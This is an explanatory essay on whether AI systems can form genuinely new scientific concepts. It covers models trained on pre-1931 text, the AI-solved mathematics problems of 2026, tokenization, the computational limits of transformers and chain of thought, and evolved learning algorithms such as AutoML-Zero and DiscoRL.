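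One test used the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons, but each electron's energy depends on the light's colour. This is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave, and in 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets of energy. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a feature in *Nature*, reports that Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. The model didn't develop this idea, and most of its other answers failed, imitating the style of old physics texts without explaining how the observations fitted together. The model also didn't find general relativity, even when Hla gave it the thought experiment about a person in an elevator that had helped Einstein.

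The answer about pulses is weak evidence of discovery. The additional physics texts may have included Planck's 1900 work on packets of energy, and many older books discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles. A model that produces many answers will also sometimes come close to the truth by recombining phrases.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters, trained only on texts that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but it never derived a coherent system with the Sun at the centre. A version trained only on general texts wrote such statements more often than one trained further on geocentric astronomy, so the statements probably didn't come from reasoning about the planets.

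### Python for a model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases. This cutoff is too late for a test on general relativity, but the model could still be asked to anticipate later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines or a 1942 patent for photocopying.

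Levine and colleagues have so far tested whether talkie can learn Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They showed it a few Python functions as examples, asked it to write new ones, and gave it 100 attempts at each problem. They compared it with models of the same design trained on modern web pages, which include a lot of code. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems, though they improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

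In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model had to write the function that decodes it:

```
encode:  new position = old position + 5
decode:  new position = old position − 5
```

The model changed the plus sign to a minus sign, which Levine and colleagues take as a hint that it understands inverse functions. That is plausible, but people wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1930. The model had to apply a familiar concept in an unfamiliar notation, so the result is useful evidence of generalisation but not of a new concept.

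Leakage happens when text from after the cutoff gets into the training data by mistake. The test on Python is fairly safe from it, but tests on history or science are less so. Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of the laws he had signed. According to 张, it could sometimes even answer questions about the 1950s.

Leakage is hard to prevent because old documents often have the wrong date or contain later additions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". For their own model, TypewriterLM, they removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from 54 billion tokens of text. Developers usually teach models to follow instructions using examples written by people today or by modern models. To avoid exposing TypewriterLM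 to modern ideas, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from a historical passage or a short list of common words such as "the". They still warn that leakage is difficult to eliminate completely.

### Weak models and failed tests

Leakage could explain a success in one of these tests, but not a failure. The models may have failed simply because they are weak. The table shows results that Luo and colleagues collected on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the coloured grid puzzles also called ARC. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

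| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some questions are unfair to the older models because they concern discoveries made after the models' training data was written. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions from their own tests roughly halved the gap between talkie and its modern twin. Even so, we wouldn't expect a model that scores no better than chance on school science questions to discover general relativity, whatever its training data contained.

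Making these models much stronger is difficult because little old text survives in digital form. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. Reinforcement learning might make up for the missing text, as it did for the lack of human games when AlphaZero learned chess, but someone would have to supply problems in the physics of 1911 with answers that a program could check.

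A control would make failures easier to interpret. Researchers could choose an idea that physicists had reached before the cutoff, remove the texts that discuss it from the training data, and ask the model to rediscover it from the evidence those physicists had. If the model can't recover a fairly easy idea, its failure on general relativity shows only that the model is weak.

### Hiding ideas from modern models

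Another approach starts with a strong modern model and suppresses its knowledge of a particular idea. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes an experiment that did this for well-known algorithms using unlearning, a type of training meant to make a model forget something. When the models then tried to reinvent the algorithms, they failed on nearly half, and mostly succeeded on those with a simple structure or central idea.

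Unlearning may not remove everything a model knows about an algorithm, so some successes may come from partial memory. The failures are ambiguous too, because unlearning can damage related knowledge that the model would need to derive the algorithm. In another condition, the researchers left the model's knowledge intact but stopped it from writing the algorithm's name. The recovery rate still fell sharply, which suggests that models often rely on a name to retrieve a known solution.

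*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a related test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. For example, Einstein and Hendrik Lorentz used the same formula for how an object's mass seems to grow with speed, but Lorentz kept the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, which Einstein didn't need. The test used three historical episodes and two that the researchers invented. The table shows how often the model chose correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

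| Episode | With real names | With names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein and Lorentz | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy | 67% | 42% |
| Made-up episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

Replacing the names made no difference to the relativity question, because the model could still recognise the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2). On the other historical episodes, its success seems to depend on remembering what happened. But memory can't explain the high score on the made-up episodes, since nobody had written about them. Meaningful names may help a model reason as well as remember, so a test that removes them may underestimate the model. Five episodes are too few to separate these effects.

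### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models would fail the test on general relativity for a deeper reason. The argument relies on a distinction by the philosopher Charles Peirce between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a set of premises, and induction finds general rules in many examples. Abduction proposes something that would explain a surprising result. Einstein's reasoning about gravity shows how it works:

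- Rule: in an accelerating elevator, all objects seem to fall at the same rate.
- Surprising result: all objects near the Earth fall at the same rate.
- Proposed explanation: gravity is the same kind of thing as acceleration.

Zahavy thinks induction couldn't have produced this idea because Newton's predictions were almost all correct. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little reason to replace the theory. Deduction couldn't have produced the idea either, because deduction needs premises to start from. According to Zahavy, Einstein found the new premise by imagining what a falling person would feel. Language models have no such physical experience, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and observe the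 results.

Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's premises, and could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in the theory of electromagnetism. Such a conflict gives a system a reason to change its theory even when the theory's predictions are accurate. The agreement between inertial and gravitational mass is another reason, since a theory that explains it needs one quantity where Newton needed two.

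Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered nearly the right equations in 1912–13, rejected them by mistake and published a much more complicated theory instead. Adding Vulcan to Newton's theory would have looked like a simpler repair than learning the geometry of curved space. This is a good objection to a search that accepts a change only if it immediately makes the theory shorter or more accurate. But a system can also explore changes that don't improve the theory immediately, so the objection doesn't show that a language model is incapable of the search.

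Zahavy also counts the coloured grid puzzles in ARC as a test of abduction, because a solver must guess a hidden rule from a few examples. Newer AI systems are much better at these puzzles, so they can apparently perform some abduction. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about physical experience. Einstein's account of his own thinking is good evidence that imagined sensations helped him, but it doesn't show that they were necessary to reach the idea.

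### Replies to Zahavy

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* describes two replies of this kind. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations mostly by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the equivalence principle isn't the only route to the equations, but quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a good diagram can reveal without any physical sensation. The equivalence principle may be an example, since it equates two kinds of mass.

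The paper itself, by Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda, uses the example of Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, because every possible frequency of radiation received the same average energy, kT, and there was no limit to the number of frequencies. Here T is the temperature and k is a constant. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy only in units of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy at each frequency then becomes

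hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

If energy comes only in multiples of hν, the average energy per mode is close to kT at low frequencies. When hν is ten times kT, the average is only about 1/2,200 of kT, so high frequencies contribute almost nothing and the total energy is finite. Planck reached this premise through mathematics, without imagining any bodily experience, which makes it a strong counterexample to the view that new premises in physics always require one.

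Balani and Panda are less convincing when they claim that induction couldn't have led to Planck's premise because no data pointed to it. As 张 notes, Planck already had a formula that fitted the experiments well, and he was looking for an explanation of it.

Their own theory is that a system abandons a rule only when being wrong carries a physical penalty, which a language model with fixed weights doesn't incur. As evidence, they cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent on harder causal questions while the spread of its output probabilities hardly changed. This suggests that the model didn't detect its own mistakes, which is a weakness. But reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to errors, and an agent can revise its hypothesis when a test fails. It is also unclear why the penalty has to be physical, since keeping the classical theory would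 not have made Planck use more energy.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from a probabilistic model by Kalai and Vempala in which the training data give almost no reason to prefer an unseen true statement to the many unseen false ones. Under that assumption, no learning algorithm can make discoveries. The paper then adds a frontier of conjectures that the data make more plausible than random statements but don't settle. A language model can make discoveries there, but it will also assert falsehoods. If one in ten conjectures is true and the model can't tell which, it will produce about nine false statements for each discovery.

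That ratio matters much less when there is a reliable way to check conjectures. Checking can take years in physics. Astronomers first measured how the Sun bends starlight in 1919, four years after Einstein completed general relativity. A computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof in minutes. Zahavy accepts that mathematics may not need physical experience, but he thinks it still needs abduction.

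### Famous problems solved in 2026

People had already stated the famous mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026, so any new concepts would have to be in the solutions.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose its scale carefully. Most points in a large grid have 12 others exactly 5 grid spacings away, because 5² + 0² = 3² + 4² = 25. If we shrink the grid so that this distance becomes 1, n points have nearly 6n such pairs. If we use a distance of √1105 spacings instead, most points have 32 such neighbours, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, and n points have nearly 16n pairs. The model proved that other arrangements can do much better than grids like these, which Erdős had conjectured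 was impossible.

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-authored the study in which a network predicted orbits without finding Newton's law, considers the model's answer a real conceptual advance. 张 reports him saying that the model didn't find it by brute force but introduced some new, small abstractions. He adds that the model drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, whereas Einstein made his breakthrough from seemingly unrelated things.

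Gangloff emphasises what stayed the same, writing that the contributions of 2026 came "within a relatively fixed conceptual framework" and pursued a fixed goal stated in that framework. His other example is Claude's largely autonomous translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took eleven days. People had supplied both the question and the proof. A proof can define useful new objects while answering an old question in its original terms, so the two readings are compatible.

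The Jacobian conjecture is a good example of an old question with an answer in its own terms. It concerns functions made of polynomials, such as

F(x, y) = (x, y + x²)

The function that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, (x, y − x²). The function's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches small areas, is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that every polynomial function whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. In July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions.

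To check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, we only have to calculate the Jacobian determinant and find two points that the function sends to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the one that was found is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. It is just a list of polynomials, which mathematicians could have written down at any time since they first posed the question. Finding it therefore produced a new result without expanding what polynomials can express. Some idea must have narrowed the search, but we can't tell from the counterexample alone whether that idea was new.

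A proof that something is impossible usually gives more room for new concepts, because it has to rule out every possible method. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are

determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc

There are short ways to calculate the determinant of a large matrix. The proofs show that any method of calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Mathematicians had defined both quantities and the classes VP and VNP long before the proofs. To find out whether the proofs introduced a new concept, mathematicians have to compare the intermediate definitions in the proofs with earlier work.

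That comparison is difficult for anyone outside the companies. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, points out that nobody can confirm that an idea is new to a model without access to its training data and a way to search it. The same idea might appear there in another language or notation. Mossel also asks for full transcripts, which would show how much help people gave, and for records of failed attempts. The objection about training data is strong against claims about individual ideas but weaker against the results as a whole, because a model couldn't have copied the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. It could still have been the first to combine parts that were all in its training data.

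Twenty-five Fields medalists, including Tao, raised a different concern in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. A proof can settle a question without giving mathematicians a better way to think about the subject.

The 2026 results show that AI systems can find answers that expert mathematicians had missed for decades, something the small historical models could never have shown. But they don't show whether a system would have asked those questions itself or invented the subjects the questions belong to. An AI system might form a new framework while solving a problem it was given, just as mathematicians developed homology partly to explain Euler's formula. Colton and colleagues noted that a concept's real value may become clear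 much later, so recognising such a framework may take years. The best evidence of one would be mathematicians adopting a definition from an AI-written proof and using it to ask questions they couldn't have asked before.

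## What stays fixed in a neural system: tokenizer, architecture and objective

Training a language model on old text changes its data, but developers still choose its tokenizer, architecture and objective before training starts. The tokenizer splits text into pieces, the architecture sets how the network processes them, and the objective is the score that training is meant to improve. Training adjusts the weights but normally doesn't change these three parts, so they may form a fixed vocabulary of their own.

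### How a tokenizer gets its pieces

According to *SOMBRERO* (2026), most modern language models use a tokenizer that builds its vocabulary before training begins. A common method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours. If a text contains "even" four times, "ten" three times, "seven" twice and "ever" once, BPE first joins "e" and "n", which appear together nine times.

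| Merge | Pair | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + n | 9 | en |
| 2 | e + v | 7 | ev |
| 3 | ev + en | 6 | even |
| 4 | t + en | 3 | ten |

*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) explains that the tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. The word "eleven" starts as six letters and ends as three tokens: e, l and even. The token "even" appears in two odd numbers because BPE counts letters and uses no information about their meaning.

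BPE is close to library learning, since it finds recurring fragments and names them. Each token is an explicit definition that we can replace with its letters. The network can't do this directly, because it receives an arbitrary number for each token and has to learn the spelling from other text.

If the vocabulary keeps every individual character, a model can still read and write any text, so the tokenizer doesn't limit its span. But some tokenizers lose information. The one in the study of phonemic language models replaces anything outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, so training can't teach a model to tell two unknown characters apart.

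The more common effect is on reach, and arithmetic shows it well. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. The tokenizer grouped the digits of longer numbers from the left. Commas made it group them from the right:

```
from the left:    876|5 + 432|1 = 130|86
from the right:   8|765 + 4|321 = 13|086
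```

In the second line, the last token of the answer depends only on the last tokens of the two numbers (765 + 321 = 1,086, which gives 086 and a carry of 1). In the first line, 876 + 432 is 1,308, but the answer's first token is 130, and the 8 begins the next token.

Singh and Strouse found that the models were considerably more accurate when numbers were written with commas. Without commas, the models' errors followed regular patterns, and the models could recover much of the lost accuracy by first rewriting the numbers in the other grouping. The weights were the same throughout, so the models could already do many of these sums, and the grouping determined how easily they did them. Both models are now old, and other developers had already switched to one token per digit.

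### Learning where to split text

The obvious alternative to tokens is to give the network plain bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, but this makes the input longer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a 200-token English sentence that becomes 1,000 bytes. A standard transformer compares each position with every earlier one, so an input five times as long requires about 25 times as many comparisons.

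Newer designs group the bytes inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate small model to predict each next byte, and starts a new group where the prediction is uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

If the next byte is equally likely to be any of eight values, its entropy H is 3 bits. If one value has a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, H is 0.08 bits. Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a familiar word and high after it, so the groups of bytes often match meaningful units. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models of this kind overtook token-based ones at about 10²² training operations. But it criticises the entropy rule as still a hand-chosen heuristic, and proposes learning the boundaries by reinforcement learning.

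*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces H-Net, which also has no separate rule for splitting text. An encoder reads the bytes and divides them into chunks, a main network processes one vector per chunk, and a decoder converts the results back into bytes. Training adjusts the chunk boundaries along with the rest of the model.

By late 2026, even special components for segmentation looked optional. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers on bytes without them, changing only the training method and the input codes. As these models grew larger, they consistently beat token-based ones. They also formed their own units by collecting information about nearby bytes at certain positions. When Wang and colleagues restricted up to a quarter of the middle layers to the information collected at those positions,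 performance on other tasks held up.

Of the three, the tokenizer is the weakest candidate for a new set of primitives, because a network can learn its own way of grouping bytes. Bytes are still a human code, though, and they are not neutral between languages. UTF-8, the usual standard, stores an English letter in one byte and most Chinese characters in three, so the same idea can take more bytes in one language than in another.

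### What one pass through a transformer can compute

The architecture imposes a more serious limit because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position combines information from earlier positions. A longer text adds more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this precise using circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length n. The paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes only functions in TC⁰ if the length of its internal numbers in bits is proportional to log n. That is enough precision to record a position in the text (about 20 bits for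 a million tokens). Roughly, the proof works because threshold gates can add many numbers in constant depth, so each transformer layer adds only a constant amount to the circuit's depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than is practical.

TC⁰ includes multiplication and division, so the class isn't trivial. The table lists some problems that lie outside TC⁰ if certain standard assumptions hold. NC¹ is the class of problems solved by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows like log n. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

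| Problem | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Following arbitrary rearrangements of five objects | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Solving systems of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Deciding whether some setting makes a logical formula true | TC⁰ ≠ NP |

The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of every length, so a large transformer may still solve all these problems at the lengths people use. The theorem also covers only a single pass, in which the model doesn't read its own earlier output.

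AI systems changed complexity theory a great deal in the autumn of 2026, but these assumptions still stand. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how long it takes to solve logical formulas like those in the last row. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, which is below exponential but above every polynomial, so the result doesn't put these problems in P. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP provide no technique for separating the ordinary, non-algebraic classes.

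The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on 3 December that P versus NP was still open, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still treats TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as an assumption. Many results also depended on the exponential time hypothesis, which failed, so there is reason for some caution about any result that rules something out on the basis of an unproved assumption.

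### Following five cards

The first problem in the table shows how writing things down gets around the limit. Five cards lie in a row, and each instruction in a list moves three of them in a circle. "Rotate 1, 2, 3" moves the card in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1.

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Rotate 1, 2, 3 | C A B D E |
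| Rotate 3, 4, 5 | C A E B D |
| Rotate 1, 2, 3 | E C A B D |
| Rotate 2, 4, 5 | E D A C B |

The order of the instructions matters, because swapping the first two changes the third line to E A B C D. A network therefore can't just count how often each instruction occurs. It could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but 128 instructions need seven such rounds and 256 need eight. Any fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough sequence, unless there is a shortcut that nobody has found.

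If the model writes the arrangement after each instruction and reads it back, each line depends only on the previous line and one new instruction. A single pass can easily compute that. The model makes n passes for a list of n instructions, so the number of sequential steps grows with the problem.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on an equivalent problem, with all 60 rearrangements that such rotations can produce. Models that wrote every intermediate result were always right, for up to 128 instructions. When filler replaced the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about what guessing would give (1.7 per cent). Without written steps, a two-layer model could follow about the first 8 instructions, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110.

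These failures fit the theory but don't confirm that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. He and colleagues also tried a different set of 60 operations, which a known TC⁰ circuit can handle. At 128 instructions, models that didn't write out their steps were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessed the rest. The architecture can express the full solution, but training didn't produce it.

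### A gain in span

How much written reasoning adds to what a transformer can compute depends on the number of reasoning steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved the results for logarithmic and polynomial numbers of steps, with a slightly adapted transformer in the polynomial case. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the result for about n steps.

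| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a program can do with log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Includes following any system with a fixed number of states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the proof for the last row. The model simulates a Turing machine, a simple computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. For each step, the model writes a token that records what the machine did. It finds the machine's current position by adding up the earlier moves, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

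If the assumptions above hold, the written steps truly extend the system's span, because no single pass can replace them for every n. An explicit definition, by contrast, can be rewritten in the old language. Stacking more layers would handle one particular length, just as three "parent" links define a great-grandparent. Covering all lengths requires a loop, as defining "ancestor" required recursion. The loop must also carry real information, because filler tokens widen a single pass without adding sequential steps.

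However, the gain comes from the designers, who feed each output back to the network as input. A defender of Fodor would count that loop as part of the base language and conclude that training adds nothing to the span. The loop also makes the computation longer. When He and colleagues trained models to write the result only after every second, third or later instruction, none did better than chance.

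Large models are still far from using this whole span. Qwen3-32B, writing out its reasoning, solved 62 per cent of He and colleagues' problems with four instructions and 29 per cent with eight. The November study of state tracking also tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models. They did well when each instruction set a variable to a stated value, but much worse on long lists of instructions like x = x + 5 or x = y, and scored close to zero on the hardest.

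Other architectures can express more to begin with. Gated DeltaNet, a design used in several recent models, carries a store of numbers from each token to the next and multiplies part of it by 1 − β. The range the designer allows for β affects what the model can express. If β can range only from 0 to 1, the multiplication can shrink a number but not change its sign. If β can go up to 2, the factor can be −1, and a stored number that flips between 1 and −1 tracks whether a count is odd or even. With this wider range, a single network can follow any system with a fixed number of states, over inputs of any length, without generating any text along the way. Because of rounding, a network with the narrower range can also tell odd from even in some cases.

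Feedback can also be internal information rather than words. The model in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) passes such information forward and learns from the states of its teacher, an ordinary transformer of the same size. On sequences of rearrangements of five objects, it solved all those of length up to 12 and half of those of length 16, while its teacher was at chance beyond length 8.

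Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They also suggest, without evidence, that these limits could help, since learning may be easier with a narrower range of functions.

### What the objective rewards

The objective doesn't change which functions a network can express. It works as a standard of judgement, like the ratings in AM, and so affects which functions training finds. In pretraining, the standard is next-token loss, the average over the training text of

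−log₂ p(next token | earlier tokens)

By this measure, a feature's value is the number of bits it saves multiplied by how often it helps. A feature that saves 0.01 bits on every token lowers the average by 0.01 bits per token, while one that saves 5 bits on one token in 100,000 lowers it by 0.00005. The first is worth 200 times as much, even though it may be a punctuation habit and the second a deep idea in mathematics.

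The loss leaves out other things a scientist would care about. DreamCoder's score counts the length of both its library and its solutions, but next-token loss gives no direct credit for explaining already accurate predictions more briefly. It also gives a network no immediate reward for distinguishing two situations that lead to the same next token, such as two Othello boards with the same legal moves.

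Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer gives two correct solutions the same reward, even if one contains an idea that would help with many other problems. Because the problems are given, the reward also can't favour a good question over a dull one.

Experiments by He and colleagues compare training targets under fairly controlled conditions. In one version, a four-layer network was trained to give the correct arrangement at every position, and it learned to follow about 30 instructions in a single pass. In another, the target text contained the arrangement only after every k-th instruction, and the network's accuracy stayed at chance. When k is small, too few layers can't explain this failure, since the network could follow about 30 instructions in the first version. The network probably needed the skipped arrangements as features, and the second objective gave no direct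 signal for them. The answer format also differed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective.

A better objective can't make up for an architecture that is too shallow. Even when models were trained on the right answer at every position, their accuracy collapsed once the list of instructions was long enough. After reinforcement learning on lists of 32 instructions, models reached 71 to 80 per cent accuracy with their written steps and fell to chance without them.

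### Are these just new primitives?

On a strict reading, a neural system also has a fixed primitive vocabulary, made up of its tokenizer, architecture and objective. People chose these parts, training doesn't change them, and they constrain everything the network learns. The usual reply is that they are far more general than AM's sets and lists.

That reply is wrong about span when a transformer makes only a single pass. AM's LISP had recursion and could express any computation, while one pass of a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰. With unlimited written steps, a transformer can also express any computation. The reply is much stronger as a claim about reach. AM needed new hand-written concepts before it could work on geometry, whereas transformers of much the same design have learned modular addition, chess and the orbits of planets without anyone writing concepts for those subjects.

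But each of those networks had its own training data, often a great deal of it, which did part of the job that AM's primitives did. An exact comparison would have to count both. The invariance theorem isn't enough to make that comparison, so someone would have to measure particular concepts.

AM and a neural network can be compared by description length, measured in bits. One example is the list of 1,000 bits that marks which numbers are prime. For AM, the description length is the number of bits in the shortest definition of the list it has found. For a network, it is the total next-token loss on the list, with each bit predicted from the ones before. That total is 1,000 bits if the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability every time, and about 14.5 bits if it gives every correct bit a probability of 99 per cent.

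Researchers could add up these lengths over many concepts, give both systems the same computing time, and report separately how many bits of code and data people supplied to each. The concepts would have to be missing from both AM's starting definitions and the network's training data. Primes would be a poor choice because any large collection of text already explains them.

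## Systems that search for their own architectures and learning rules

If the architecture and objective act as a fixed vocabulary, an obvious response is to let a program change them too. Researchers have built systems that evolve learning algorithms, rewrite their own code, or redesign a network while it trains. Each system can change something that people used to fix in advance, but still depends on parts it can't change.

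### Evolving a learning algorithm

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete machine-learning algorithms without supplying neural networks or derivatives. Its primitives were 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. Each algorithm has three parts that share a small memory. Setup puts starting values in the memory, Predict produces an answer, and Learn receives the correct answer and changes the memory.

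The search starts with a population of empty programs. It scores each program by training it on some examples and measuring its errors on others. In each cycle, the search picks a few programs at random (usually ten), copies the best one and usually makes a random change to the copy. The change may add or remove an instruction, replace all the instructions in one part of the program, or alter what an instruction reads or writes. The search then adds the copy to the population and removes the oldest program.

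To see whether evolution could rediscover neural networks, Real and colleagues generated data from small two-layer networks. When the data came from one network, evolution simply wrote that network's weights into the program. With many networks, no single set of weights worked, and evolution found a program that learns them. Here x is the input, and M and v are the weights of the first and second layers:

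```
predict:  h = M · x
          prediction = v · max(0, h)

learn:    error = correct answer − prediction
          d = rate × error for each unit with h ≥ 0, and 0 for the others
          add (unit's d) × (unit's v) × (input) to each weight in M
          add d to v
```

This is backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error. The change to M follows the exact gradient, but the change to v is approximate because the exact version would also multiply by each unit's activity.

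Real and colleagues made the search easier by allowing only the operations such a network needs and fixing the length of each part to match the known solution. Without restrictions, there are about 2.4 × 10²⁵ ways to choose operations for the evolved program's 14 instructions from a set of 65, before choosing each instruction's inputs and outputs. Trying them all at 100 million programs a second, roughly the top speed of the largest runs, would take about 8 billion years.

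In a second experiment, they lifted these restrictions and had the algorithms distinguish two kinds of small image. The best one was right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network. It used several techniques researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the input and scaling every gradient to the same length. Evolution also adapted to the amount of data. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, which can help when data is scarce, while none of the 30 runs with 800 examples did.

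Like AM, AutoML-Zero makes new programs by changing old ones. AM's heuristics proposed the changes and Lenat's formulas rated the results, whereas AutoML-Zero changes code at random and measures each algorithm's errors on new examples. Those errors are a much more reliable measure than Lenat's formulas, but only of how well an algorithm learns the chosen tasks. A concept like primes would not improve an algorithm's score unless it reduced those errors.

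AutoML-Zero builds its programs from basic operations, but these programs can't express an especially wide range of algorithms. They handle one example at a time and have no loops of their own, so they can't express some common techniques, such as batch normalization, which uses statistics from several examples at once. They also can't define functions, so evolution has to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

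### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the equations that turn rewards into changes in an agent's behaviour. They also decide what the agent should predict along the way, such as its total future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a method that discovers both what to predict and how to learn from it. A later paper, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes DiscoRL, a system that does this at large scale.

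DiscoRL replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network called the meta-network, which takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and produces a loss. The loss determines how the agent changes its predictions and its policy (how likely it is to take each action). Some of the agent's predictions have no assigned meaning, so training determines what they represent.

Let θ be the agent's weights, η the meta-network's weights, L the loss and J the agent's performance. In simplified form, training has two levels:

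```
agent:         θ′ = θ − α · ∂L(θ, η)/∂θ
meta-network:  η′ = η + β · ∂J(θ′)/∂η
```

The second line improves the rule according to how well the agent does after using it. As an invented example, suppose an agent has one weight, θ = 1, and performs best when the weight is 2. Its performance after the update is J = −(θ′ − 2)², where θ′ is the updated weight. The rule adds 2η to the weight, so if η is 0.1, θ′ is 1.2. The derivative of J with respect to η is −2 × (1.2 − 2) × 2 = 3.2. Because it is positive, training increases η and the next agent takes a larger step.

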